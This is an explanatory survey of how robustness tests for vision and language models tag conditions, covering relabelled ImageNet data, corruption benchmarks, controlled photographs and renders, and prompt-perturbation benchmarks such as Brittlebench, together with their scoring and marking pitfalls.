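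Annotators also checked whether the task label was right, and disagreed with it for 2,476 images, or 18.1%. The researchers showed those images to a second group of people from several continents, who rejected the label in nearly half of their answers. People from the region where the photograph was taken were about as likely to reject it as people from elsewhere (49.1% and 46.8%), so cultural misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement.

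### When the task label is wrong

Wrong labels could also explain some of ImageNet-X's weak slices. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared ImageNet's original labels with an earlier relabelling and found that the original labels and the models were least accurate under the same factors. They briefly mention this as a potential explanation for the models' weaknesses, but it deserves more attention.

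The tagging method would push mislabelled images into certain slices, because annotators compared each image with typical images of its labelled class. One ImageNet photograph is labelled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge. An annotator who compares it with three piers has good reason to tick shape or subcategory, since none of the sixteen boxes means "this is something else". If they do, a model that correctly predicts "suspension bridge" will appear to have trouble with unusually shaped piers.

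That example comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled the whole validation set. It found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. Extra valid labels are a particular problem for images tagged "multiple objects" or "object blocking". Vishniakov and colleagues note that when something covers the object, models often name the thing in front. If that thing also belongs to an ImageNet class, the model's answer is marked wrong even though it names an object in the picture.

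Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how often the images that models get wrong are mislabelled. All 66 ordinary classifiers in the main analysis got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a clear verdict in the new annotations, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. For 71%, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. Only 11% were hard in the sense most people would imagine, with a correct label and a single labelled object that no classifier could name.

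These are extreme cases, and wrong labels are less common among a single model's mistakes. Guo found wrong labels on 28% of the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong. That is still far above 11.1%, but most of the model's mistakes were on images whose original label was acceptable.

Wrong labels alone could explain the vision transformer's error ratio of about 2 if they were much more common in the texture slice than overall. Suppose that every wrong label counts as a mistake, that 11% of labels are wrong overall, and that the model is equally accurate on correctly labelled images in every slice. About 29% of the labels in the texture slice would then have to be wrong to produce its 33% error rate. That share is high but possible for 283 photographs of things that look unlike their supposed class. The new labels and the sixteen tags cover the same 50,000 images, so researchers could check this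 directly by rescoring each slice.

Correcting the labels won't remove every weakness. Volkov and colleagues scored models against the new labels on images with one valid label. GPT-5.4 was right on 80.9% of the images whose original label was correct, but on only 46.1% of those whose original label was wrong. For EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet, the figures were 96.9% and 35.6%. Some of these images are simply difficult. One shows a desert snake that was originally labelled as another, and non-experts can barely tell the two apart. Models trained on ImageNet may also have learned its mistakes, and the new labels come from seven annotators who were not experts on most of the classes. A weak slice can therefore contain both bad labels and hard images, and often the same image has both problems.

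### Tags for the models of 2026

Volkov and colleagues also extended the idea behind ImageNet-X with five tags of their own. These tags describe an object directly instead of comparing it with typical images. For example, "rendition" means the object is a toy, drawing or other imitation, and "text-recognition" means that someone has to read writing in the image to identify the object.

They scored ten models on images with one valid label. The 284 text-recognition images separated the models most clearly. Qwen3-VL's accuracy was 15.6 points higher on these than on all single-label images, and GPT-5.4's was 9.5 points higher, because both can read. The accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a classifier without language training, was 6.7 points lower.

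All ten models did worse on the 410 renditions. EfficientNetV2 lost 9.8 points and GPT-5.4 only 2.3, which is about nine images. But GPT-5.4 was less accurate on renditions than EfficientNetV2 (75.6% vs. 79.0%) because its overall accuracy was lower. The drop on renditions is a good reason to doubt the 2022 suggestion by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues that the best models seemed to have closed the gap for unusual styles. That suggestion was based on only 44 images, though "style" and "rendition" are not quite the same condition.

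## Can the condition be built into an image instead of tagged afterwards?

The people who tagged ImageNet had to judge what was unusual about each photograph. An evaluator can avoid much of that judgement by choosing the condition first and making or finding an image to match. The evaluator can distort an existing photograph, have someone take a new one following instructions, search for one that differs in a single respect, or render a scene on a computer.

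### Distorting photographs by set amounts

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 kinds of digital corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. The corruptions include random pixel noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, has 75 altered versions of every photograph, or 3.75 million images.

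The tags for type and severity are almost exact. But ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image tagged as noise also has a little compression, which is another of the 15 corruptions.

A model's *corruption error* (CE) compares its mistakes under one corruption with those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

CE(c) = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the five severities

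Fog often hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so dividing by AlexNet's errors helps by putting the corruptions on a similar scale. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Suppose a model is wrong on 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 50% of images as the fog thickens, and AlexNet is wrong on 50%, 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%. The sums are 165 and 300, so the model's CE for fog is 55%. That could just mean the model is better at everything, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a *relative* corruption error, which subtracts each model's error rate on the unaltered images before summing. If those rates are 15% and 44%, the model's errors rise by a total of 90 points over the five severities and AlexNet's by 80, which gives a relative CE of 113%. Fog therefore raises the model's error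 rate slightly more than AlexNet's, even though the model is far more accurate in fog.

The 2019 scores are out of date, but they showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) was 76.7. It made 55% as many mistakes as AlexNet on unaltered images, 66% as many in fog, and 89% as many with frosted-glass blur. Its relative advantage over AlexNet was smaller under all 15 corruptions than on unaltered images.

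Later models do better, but the drops are still large. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024), whose scores are now dated, artificial snow cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.1% to 44.3%, and that of DINOv2, a newer model trained without task labels, from 84.5% to 67.2%. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (July 2026) tested six well-known classifiers under six artificial corruptions. Their average accuracy ranged from 54.0% for a ResNet-50 to 69.8% for DeiT3-B, a vision transformer.

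An average over severities can also hide which model is better for a particular use. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that the ranking of models can change with severity, including for ImageNet-C's contrast corruption. The low-severity results are more useful than the average to someone who expects light haze, although the severity levels are program settings rather than measurements such as visibility in metres.

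A model can also do well because its developers trained it on the same software effects. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this, and cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not carry over to other kinds.

### Photographs taken to order

Software can easily blur a photograph of a chair, but showing the chair from above is harder. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instead paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. They randomly assigned each photo one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, for 600 possible combinations.

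Workers read a short description of each object, usually with no example picture, so that they wouldn't all choose the same kind of teapot, for example. An animated box on the worker's phone showed how to turn the object, then stayed over the camera view so that the worker could line the object up with it. Each object took about a minute and a half, and workers earned about $10 an hour.

Barbu and colleagues threw out 48% of the 95,824 photographs. In 23% of them, the worker didn't have the object and had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Another 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have shared the same backgrounds. The remaining 50,000 images show 313 kinds of object.

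The rotation tag records the rotation the worker was told to use, which isn't always the one in the image. Workers could pose objects to within about 20 degrees, and some objects are much harder to turn than others, so the true rotations are less varied than the tags suggest.

Six models from 2012 to 2018 did 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same 113 kinds of object. In a preliminary test, seven people scored about 95%. Clutter explains some of the models' loss. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, noted that many of the photographs contain several objects, and recovered around 10 to 15% of the loss by running models on the target object alone. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports a solid improvement from cropping. Borji still agreed that the models did very badly.

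Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the three conditions they controlled. For the network ResNet-152, they report a difference of 15% between the best and worst rooms, 15% between camera angles and 20% between rotations. But they ranked the rooms separately for each kind of object before averaging, which produces a gap even if the room makes no difference.

With about 160 photographs per kind of object, each room has about 40. If ResNet-152's true accuracy were 29% in every room (its overall score on these objects), the best and worst of the four rooms would differ by nearly 15 points on average by chance. The chance gap is smaller for objects that the model almost always gets wrong, but the reported 15% is weak evidence that rooms matter much. The overall drop on ObjectNet doesn't depend on this ranking.

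### Searching for one difference at a time

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *OOD-CV*, looked for existing photographs that differ from a training set in only one respect: the object's shape, pose, texture or surroundings, or the weather. They searched the internet for odd word pairs such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", then discarded by hand any image with several unusual features.

This left 2,632 images of ten kinds of object. Five annotators shared the work, which took about 15 minutes per image and more than 650 hours in total, because they also drew a box around the object and fitted a 3D model to it. At least two other annotators checked every image.

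These tags depend on the training set, since an "unusual" pose is one that the training images lack. Zhao and colleagues therefore also removed training images that looked too much like the test images. A model trained on different images might have seen many cars in these poses.

They later made slices that combine two unusual features. These are ResNet-50's accuracies from 2021, which are history as scores but still useful for studying combinations:

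| | Usual appearance | Unusual texture | Unusual surroundings | Unusual weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual shape and pose | 85.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% | 69.2% |
| Unusual shape | 73.2% | 62.8% | 63.6% | 51.2% |
| Unusual pose | 73.8% | 61.9% | 60.7% | 49.8% |

An unusual pose lowered the score by 11.4 points and unusual surroundings lowered it by 6.5. Together they lowered it by 24.5 points, more than the 17.9 from adding the two separate drops. All six combinations in the table lowered the score by more than the sum of their separate drops.

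Zhao and colleagues report the same amplification in two other tasks, but the figures are mixed. An object detector, which has to find objects as well as name them, lost 46.5 points when both pose and surroundings were unusual. Its losses from unusual pose alone and unusual surroundings alone add up to 47.2 points, so there was no amplification. The test images that combine both conditions are also different photographs from those with only one, and may be harder for other reasons.

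The classifier's small loss from unusual surroundings may also be misleading, because Zhao and colleagues had cropped its images around the object, which removed most of the context. They suggest that the classifier doesn't rely much on context, while the detector, which lost 37 points, relies on it strongly.

### Rendering the scene

With rendered images, an evaluator can keep the same object and change anything else about the picture. Ibrahim and colleagues took 2,700 computer models of objects, 50 for each of 54 kinds, and placed them in front of photographic backgrounds. They varied pose, position, size, lighting colour and background in three designs, which add up to about 7 million images:

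- The single-factor images (1.1 million) change one factor and keep the other four at their usual values. Each object appears at 101 evenly spaced settings of pose, position, size and lighting colour, and against 25 backgrounds.
- The paired images (3.1 million) change two factors together, with 11 settings for each factor, or 10 for background.
- The all-factor images (2.7 million) change everything at once, in 1,000 random combinations per object.

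The last design can only sample the possible images, because even 11 settings per factor and 10 backgrounds give 146,410 combinations for each object, or nearly 400 million images in all.

The tests changed one factor at a time and used a simple classifier on top of each of 11 unmodified 2022 models. Accuracy fell by an average of 42 points for pose, 26 for background and 23 for size, but only 6 for position and 2 for lighting colour. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that ordinary data augmentation can imitate a shift in position or colour but can't turn an object around. Further training of the whole model raised average accuracy in the usual setting from 72% to 83%, but the drop for pose grew to 50 points.

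Ibrahim and colleagues studied the effect of varying combinations of factors in the training data. When all five factors varied, the gaps shrank for most of them, though not for lighting colour, which had little room to improve. Pose improved the most, even though varying any other single factor in training had done little for it. Varied training therefore helps, but OOD-CV's results are more direct evidence of how much performance drops when several unusual conditions occur at once.

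Rendered objects may also cause errors just because they look odd. Without further training, CLIP named only 30.1% of the objects correctly in their usual setting, and rewording the prompt made little difference. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* reports 68.3% accuracy for a CLIP model on ordinary ImageNet photographs, even though ImageNet has far more classes. Some of the 54 class names may be hard to match to a picture, but the comparison suggests that the renders are hard for CLIP before anyone changes a factor.

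### Does an edited photograph look real?

Image-editing models offer a compromise, because they can add rain to a real street photograph from a written request. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues tested how convincing the results are in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (March 2026). They took 40 clear-day photographs from a car's camera and used six methods to make fog, rain, snow and night versions of each. Two methods were traditional rule-based programs, which do things like lower the contrast for fog. The other four were generative models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Black Forest Labs.

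The jury consisted of three vision-language models, which take both images and text: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge saw the original image beside the edited version and passed the edit only if the new condition looked convincing and the rest of the scene was unchanged. This produced 480 verdicts per method.

Alibaba's Qwen passed 94.8% of the time, Google's Gemini 90.2%, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 85.8% and Black Forest Labs' Flux 62.6%. The better of the two rule-based programs passed 26.3%. The judges also assessed 40 real photographs of each condition:

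| Condition | Real photographs | Qwen | The two rule-based programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 99.2% | 97.5% | 61.7% and 64.2% |
| Rain | 93.3% | 93.3% | 19% or less |
| Snow | 91.7% | 92.5% | 19% or less |
| Night | 100% | 95.8% | 15.8% and 12.5% |

Qwen's edited images beat real photographs of snow by only one verdict out of 120. The comparison also favoured the real photographs in one respect, because the judges saw them alone and only had to say whether the condition was convincing. But the edited images may have had an advantage too, since real rain can be light and hard to see, while an editing model may produce an obvious downpour.

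The judges disagreed considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 99.4% of the real photographs but only 43.8% of the edited ones, compared with 75.9% for Claude and 72.2% for GPT-4o. Gemini was therefore the best at separating real from edited images, but averaging the jury's results makes its strictness on edits partly harder to see. For example, rain added by Google's editing model passed 86.7% of the time overall but 65.0% with Gemini as the judge.

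The four generative methods ranked in the same order whichever judges Ruck and colleagues included. They recommend using the pass rates to rank methods, not as absolute measures of realism. No human panel has checked the pass rates.

The reasons for rejection affect whether a paired comparison is valid. When the judges rejected an image from the rule-based program imgaug, it was almost always because the image looked fake. They rejected Qwen's images much less often, and two thirds of those rejections were solely because the scene had changed. If an editing model removes a pedestrian while making the street dark, the task label may be wrong, and a change in a driving system's score no longer measures the effect of night.

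### Does artificial variation predict the natural kind?

An evaluator needs artificial fog to affect models the way real fog does, so looking real is not quite the right test. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) measured this on driving scenes in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* The models had all been trained to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, using street photographs taken in ordinary weather. Agnihotri and colleagues tested them on similar photographs with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions applied at the middle severity, and on real photographs of fog, rain, snow and night.

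The correlation between a model's average score under the artificial corruptions and its score on the real conditions was 0.759, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Individual conditions varied widely:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Performance on artificial and real images matched best for snow, even though Agnihotri and colleagues note that artificial snow looks different from real snow to a person. Ruck and colleagues' jury found almost the reverse for appearance, with simple programs making passable fog and terrible snow. The two studies used different programs, but together their results are a good reason not to treat a realism score as evidence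 that a test predicts real performance.

Even a high correlation only means that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. If artificial snow lowered every model's score by 5 points and real snow lowered it by 30, the correlation would still be perfect.

Some of the 0.759 probably also comes from better models being better at everything. Taori and colleagues removed that effect by measuring effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a model's standard score predicts. Across 204 models, robustness to artificial changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. This is a serious reason not to use ImageNet-C as a general measure of robustness. It is weaker evidence about whether an artificial condition predicts its natural counterpart, because the natural tests were new photo collections such as ObjectNet and sets of neighbouring video frames. A model's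 resistance to pixel noise could easily be irrelevant to recognising a chair lying on its side, while its accuracy on artificial snow still predicted something about its accuracy on real snow.

Training experiments support this distinction. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each training image. On real photographs, its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% in unusual weather and from 76.2% to 82.1% with unusual textures, but fell slightly for unusual shapes and poses. Artificial changes in appearance therefore helped with natural changes in appearance but not with changes in geometry. *CNS-Bench* also reports that training a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photographs and generated images improved its accuracy on real photographs with a similar shift.

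*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports artificial and natural results separately, which prevents a good score on one from hiding a bad score on the other. Engineers at the foggy harbour could also photograph a few hundred scenes in real fog, then check whether the candidate models rank in the same order and lose a similar amount of accuracy in artificial fog as in real fog. If so, they can use artificial fog for questions that are hard to answer with real fog, such as how quickly accuracy falls as the same boat becomes harder to see.

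## How are formatting and wording variations labelled in tests of language models?

Evaluators usually create text variations themselves. They take a question from an existing test, add typos or change the layout, and label the result with the name of the change.

This makes tagging easy, but evaluators still have to decide which changes belong to the same type and show that each altered question has the same answer as the original. They also need a marking method that is equally fair to every version, because otherwise the marking itself may lower the score.

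### Sorting the changes into types

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues sort 15 changes into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, missing common words such as "of", merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and random runs of extra spaces.
- Prompt padding puts quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at the beginning and end.
- Prompt augmentation adds material, such as a persona for the model or an emotional phrase.
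- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or both freely.

A name like "typos" doesn't indicate how many there are. Brittlebench's default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, a much higher rate than in most people's typing. Tran (2026) points out in *perturber* that two studies can both report a result for "typos" without having made the same edit.

Tran proposes a shared catalogue of 68 changes in 11 families, each with a fixed name and settings. It has separate entries for random typos, realistic keyboard slips and typos written by a language model. Except for changes that need a language model, the same text, settings and random seed always produce the same output. The families include most of the types of variation in Brittlebench and add others, such as layout, lookalike characters and equivalent ways of writing a date. One family returns the text unchanged,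 as a baseline.

The multi-axis benchmark in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) uses tags that record a family, a subtype, a strength and a position. For example, a tag might read "surface noise, spacing, strong, at the start". The families are social register (such as politeness), surface noise (spacing, punctuation and capital letters) and structural rewriting (length, and whether the prompt is a question or a command). With these tags, an evaluator can check whether messy spacing does more harm at the start of a prompt than at the end.

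Recording a strength raises the question of who measures it. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, asks for changes at five levels of severity but tags most of them by the severity achieved. If a change requested at level 3 turns out to be as mild as level 2, its tag says level 2. The measure for most families is the share of the characters that changed:

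severity = 1 − 2 × matching characters ÷ total characters in both versions

"Color" and "colour" share 5 characters, which make up 10 of the 11 characters in the two words combined, so changing one to the other has a severity of 1 − 10/11, or 0.09. This score measures how different the text looks, not how much harder it has become. Deleting "not" from a long question would score close to zero despite changing the meaning, so meaning needs a separate check.

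The schemes also differ in what they count as harmless. In Tran's catalogue, a change is "in scope" only if a real user could naturally make it without changing the meaning, which rules out hidden instructions. Golsefid includes a family of instructions that contradict the problem and treats the original answer as still correct. It reports that all four models in the study did badly. Whether that is a failure depends on who wrote the extra instruction, because a model should resist one that a stranger has hidden in a document but should probably follow one from a user who has changed their mind.

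These schemes mostly test one change at a time, but real prompts differ in several ways at once. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a dataset that varies several dimensions together. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), these include the separators between options, the symbols that number them, the wording of the instructions, and the solved examples that some prompts give before the question. The tag is then a list with one value for each dimension. The dataset contains more than 250 million altered prompts and model outputs.

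Combining changes can lower accuracy far more than making a single change. Romanou and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, with pairs of changes, and some pairs cut its accuracy on a general knowledge test by about 45%. The order of the changes also mattered. Tran gives an example that shows why. Capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first leaves only one word to capitalise. A tag for a combination should therefore record the order of the changes.

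### What the changes cost

Romanou and colleagues used six multiple-choice tests: MMLU (school and professional subjects), ARC (school science), GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six downloadable models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. Each result is a paired comparison on the same questions.

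The paper reports the drop for every change as well as the largest drop in each group, which makes it easy to calculate the average for comparison. In this table, the first number is the largest drop in percentage points and the number in brackets is the group average. A negative number means that accuracy rose.

| Model | Word-level (6 changes) | Padding (3) | Augmentation (3) | Paraphrasing (3) |
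|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 (3.2) | 1.9 (−0.2) | 1.6 (1.0) | 0.4 (0.1) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 (5.5) | 0.8 (0.0) | 4.8 (4.3) | 5.7 (5.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 (2.5) | 5.4 (4.0) | 0.8 (0.5) | 0.5 (0.4) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 (5.8) | 21.6 (9.5) | 14.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (−2.6) |

Claude's largest drop, 6.5, comes from random runs of extra spaces, and GPT-5's, 9.3, comes from typos. The average drops are much lower, at 3.2 for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The word-level group also contains six changes instead of three, which tends to make its largest drop bigger. Even by the average, word-level changes did the most harm to both commercial models.

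Romanou and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the six tests. The 95% intervals for the largest drops overlap, at 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so we can't conclude from this table that word-level changes lower GPT-5's scores more than Claude's.

GPT-5's results are also strangely uniform. Its score fell by at least 3.5 points under every change outside the padding group, including spaces around punctuation, which lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. Such similar losses are hard to attribute to any particular change. Romanou and colleagues describe the results as a lower bound on GPT-5's performance, since it had little chance to reason.

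Findings are mixed on whether solved examples in the prompt help. Habba and colleagues found that such examples reduce sensitivity. In Brittlebench, adding examples made model rankings more stable, but the largest drop from padding grew for four of the six open models. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 16.5 to 27.3 points.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, including cases in which two similar models swapped places. The study measures agreement between rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order. In a list of six, one swap between neighbours gives 0.94, and moving one model three places gives 0.66. Without solved examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks, so the effect on the order ranged from small to large depending on the change. We also don't know how often rerunning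 the original test would change the order.

### Separating hard questions from sensitive answers

As with the artificial fog, gains and losses can cancel out in an average drop. Suppose a model answers four versions of each of four questions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Extra spaces | Reworded | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
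| 3 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | 0.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

The model scores 50% on every version, so its average drop is zero, even though its answers to half of the questions depend on how the questions are written.

Romanou and colleagues capture this by splitting the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Let pᵢ be the share of versions on which the model gets question i right, and let p be the average of these shares, which is 0.5 here. The total variance of the 16 results is then:

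total = p(1 − p) = 0.25

Some of this comes from differences between questions:

item difficulty = average of (pᵢ − p)² = (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125

The rest comes from differences between versions of the same question:

prompt sensitivity = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4 = 0.125

The two parts always add up to the total. The first equals the average of pᵢ² minus p², and the second equals p minus the average of pᵢ². When we add them, the average of pᵢ² cancels and leaves p − p², which is p(1 − p).

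The *brittleness score* is the share that comes from prompt sensitivity, which is 50% in this example. Romanou and colleagues report scores of roughly 50% for most of the open models and more than 25% for Claude and GPT-5.

Like the error ratio, this score can be high even when a model makes few errors. For example, a model might always be right on 96 of 100 questions and right half the time on the other four. Its total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196 and its prompt sensitivity is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so its brittleness score is 51%, even though rewording never affects whether it is right on 96 of the questions. The raw prompt sensitivity is therefore worth reporting too.

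Guessing also raises measured prompt sensitivity, because a model that doesn't know the answer may choose a different option whenever anything in the prompt changes. Romanou and colleagues found that prompt sensitivity accounts for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They suggest that many models now know this material about equally well, which leaves robustness as the main difference between them. But GPQA's questions are very hard, so guessing by the smaller models seems at least as likely an explanation for that benchmark.

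Another limit is that the researchers ran each version only once. Language models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the results in the table could have looked the same if the model had answered questions 2 and 3 at random. The full derivation has a third part for this random variation, but estimating it takes several runs of each version. The researchers set it to zero and therefore describe the study's prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. For Claude, they used a temperature of zero, a setting that removes most of the deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words.

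Like worst-condition accuracy, the score is comparable only between models tested on the same list of variations, because more severe typos would make every model look less robust.

### Did the meaning survive?

Romanou and colleagues count a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and nothing needed to find it is missing. They used GPT-5 with medium reasoning to check 2,400 questions altered in the four riskiest ways: typos, missing words, merged words and split words. It flagged five as failures, a pass rate of 99.8%. The failures involved words or symbols that express the logic of a question, such as a broken "greater than" or a missing "of" between two quantities.

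Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of test and change. They agreed with one another 89.2% of the time and with the GPT-5 judge 94.0%. Romanou and colleagues take this as support for the judge, but the figures are hard to reconcile with its 99.8% acceptance rate. If the judge accepts almost everything, it can disagree with the experts on 6% of questions only if they rejected about 6%.

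If 6% of the questions had become unanswerable and Claude had to guess among four options, it would lose about 0.06 × (79 − 25) = 3.2 points, which matches its average loss over these four changes. This is a worst case, because a model can often work out a question that an expert considers damaged. Lost meaning could explain part of the damage from typos and missing words, but it can't explain Claude's largest drop, which came from extra spaces, because they remove no information.

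GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases. In a separate check, three annotators rated them from 1 to 5, with a few deliberately bad ones mixed in to guard against careless rating. About 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

Tran also had Llama 3.3 70B judge whether the changes preserved meaning in 313 pairs of texts. It rated the meaning as the same in every pair for layout, padding and equivalent forms such as dates, but in only 74% of pairs for word-level changes. For changes Tran deliberately excluded, such as hidden instructions, the rate was 15%, so the judge detected a difference in most of those pairs. The 74% may be lower than Brittlebench's 99.8% partly because Tran's judge compared meanings, while Romanou and colleagues asked only whether the question still had the same answer.

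The check also revealed two defects in the program that makes the changes. Tran corrected them but doesn't say what they were. The check used only six original texts, and Tran presents it as a demonstration that the method works, not as a validated rating of each change.

The judge missed at least one apparent failure. In an example from the paper, "What is the capital of France" becomes a question that begins "Why did the capital of France". The judge passed it, although "Paris" could hardly answer a question that starts like that.

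In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite test questions in two ways, by replacing words with synonyms and by changing sentence structure. They tested 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MMLU, synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points and new sentence structures by 1.6. They conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of language.

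But Kostić and colleagues' own example raises doubts about the synonyms. The original question asks about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, and the right answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The altered version changes this to "Ladder of necessities" and changes another option from "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". They had instructed the rewriting model to keep specialist terms, but it didn't do so here. A psychology student might well hesitate over the new options.

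The size of the drops fits this explanation. If one in six altered questions had become impossible and every model guessed on those, a model that started at 86% would lose about 10 points and one that started at 39% would lose about 2. GPT-OSS-120b actually lost 9.7 points from 86.1%, and the second-smallest Gemma 3 model lost 2.7 from 38.8%. Kostić and colleagues report that larger models lost more on MMLU and take this as evidence that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. Damaged questions would produce the same pattern, because better models have more correct answers to lose.

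Brittlebench's paraphrase results also suggest this. Changing the vocabulary lowered Claude's score by only 0.1 points and Qwen3-32B's by 0.5. Brittlebench used different models and rewrites, but a general weakness to synonyms should have shown up there too.

Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. A split word is a minor problem in a history question, but it can break code, where spacing is part of the content. On HumanEval, where models write short computer programs, word-level changes cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that the model copied the broken spacing into its code, so that "number" became "numbe r" and the program wouldn't run.

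### Is the answer wrong, or only the marking?

Golsefid cites an earlier study in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points on a single task. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from the way researchers marked the answers.

A common method calculates how likely the model is to continue the prompt with each option and counts the likeliest as its answer, without having the model write one. A model that would normally write "The largest planet is Jupiter" may assign a low probability to every bare letter, and small changes in layout can then determine which letter ranks first. Other methods search the written answer for a fixed pattern, so "Jupiter" can be marked wrong if the pattern is "C".

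Hua and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six tests with 12 versions of the instructions. They marked the answers with these rigid methods where they could, and again with a language model that judged whether each written answer matched the correct one. For Gemma 2 on ARC's harder questions, accuracy under the rigid method ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

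Model rankings also became steadier, with the average rank correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92 among four open models on the same test. Using a language model as the judge made almost no difference on a mathematics test whose marking program already recognised equivalent expressions, so careful marking matters more than whether a language model does it.

This is convincing evidence that bad marking can create apparent sensitivity, but it doesn't show that the answers are stable. On GPQA, the rank correlation among the four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators also marked all 12 answers to 50 questions from each test. On 27% of the questions overall, and 48% of those from GPQA, at least one version of the instructions changed whether the model was right. Hua and colleagues describe the agreement as high, and it is high enough to keep the averages stable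 because gains and losses largely cancel. However, a user who asks a question once may still get a wrong answer because of the phrasing.

Tran's examples of changed answers don't settle the matter, because Tran marked answers by comparing the likelihood of each option, which is one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. In one example, changing "of" to "off" made a model switch from wind to snow when asked which is *not* a form of precipitation. This type of edit barely moved the average, but it changed around 50 of 1,172 answers on each model.

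Brittlebench had its models write an answer and put the chosen letter between special markers, where a program looks for it. This avoids the likelihood problem, but a model that omits the markers gets no credit, which probably explains some of the worst results for small models. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so many of its answers must have been in a form that the program couldn't read.

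Bad marking is a less likely explanation for the drop in Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. In a separate analysis of the three most damaging word-level changes, Romanou and colleagues left out every question on which the marking program couldn't find an answer, and Claude's accuracy still fell from 92.0% to 89.2%. When Claude wrote out its reasoning first, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.6%, a drop only 0.4 percentage points smaller.

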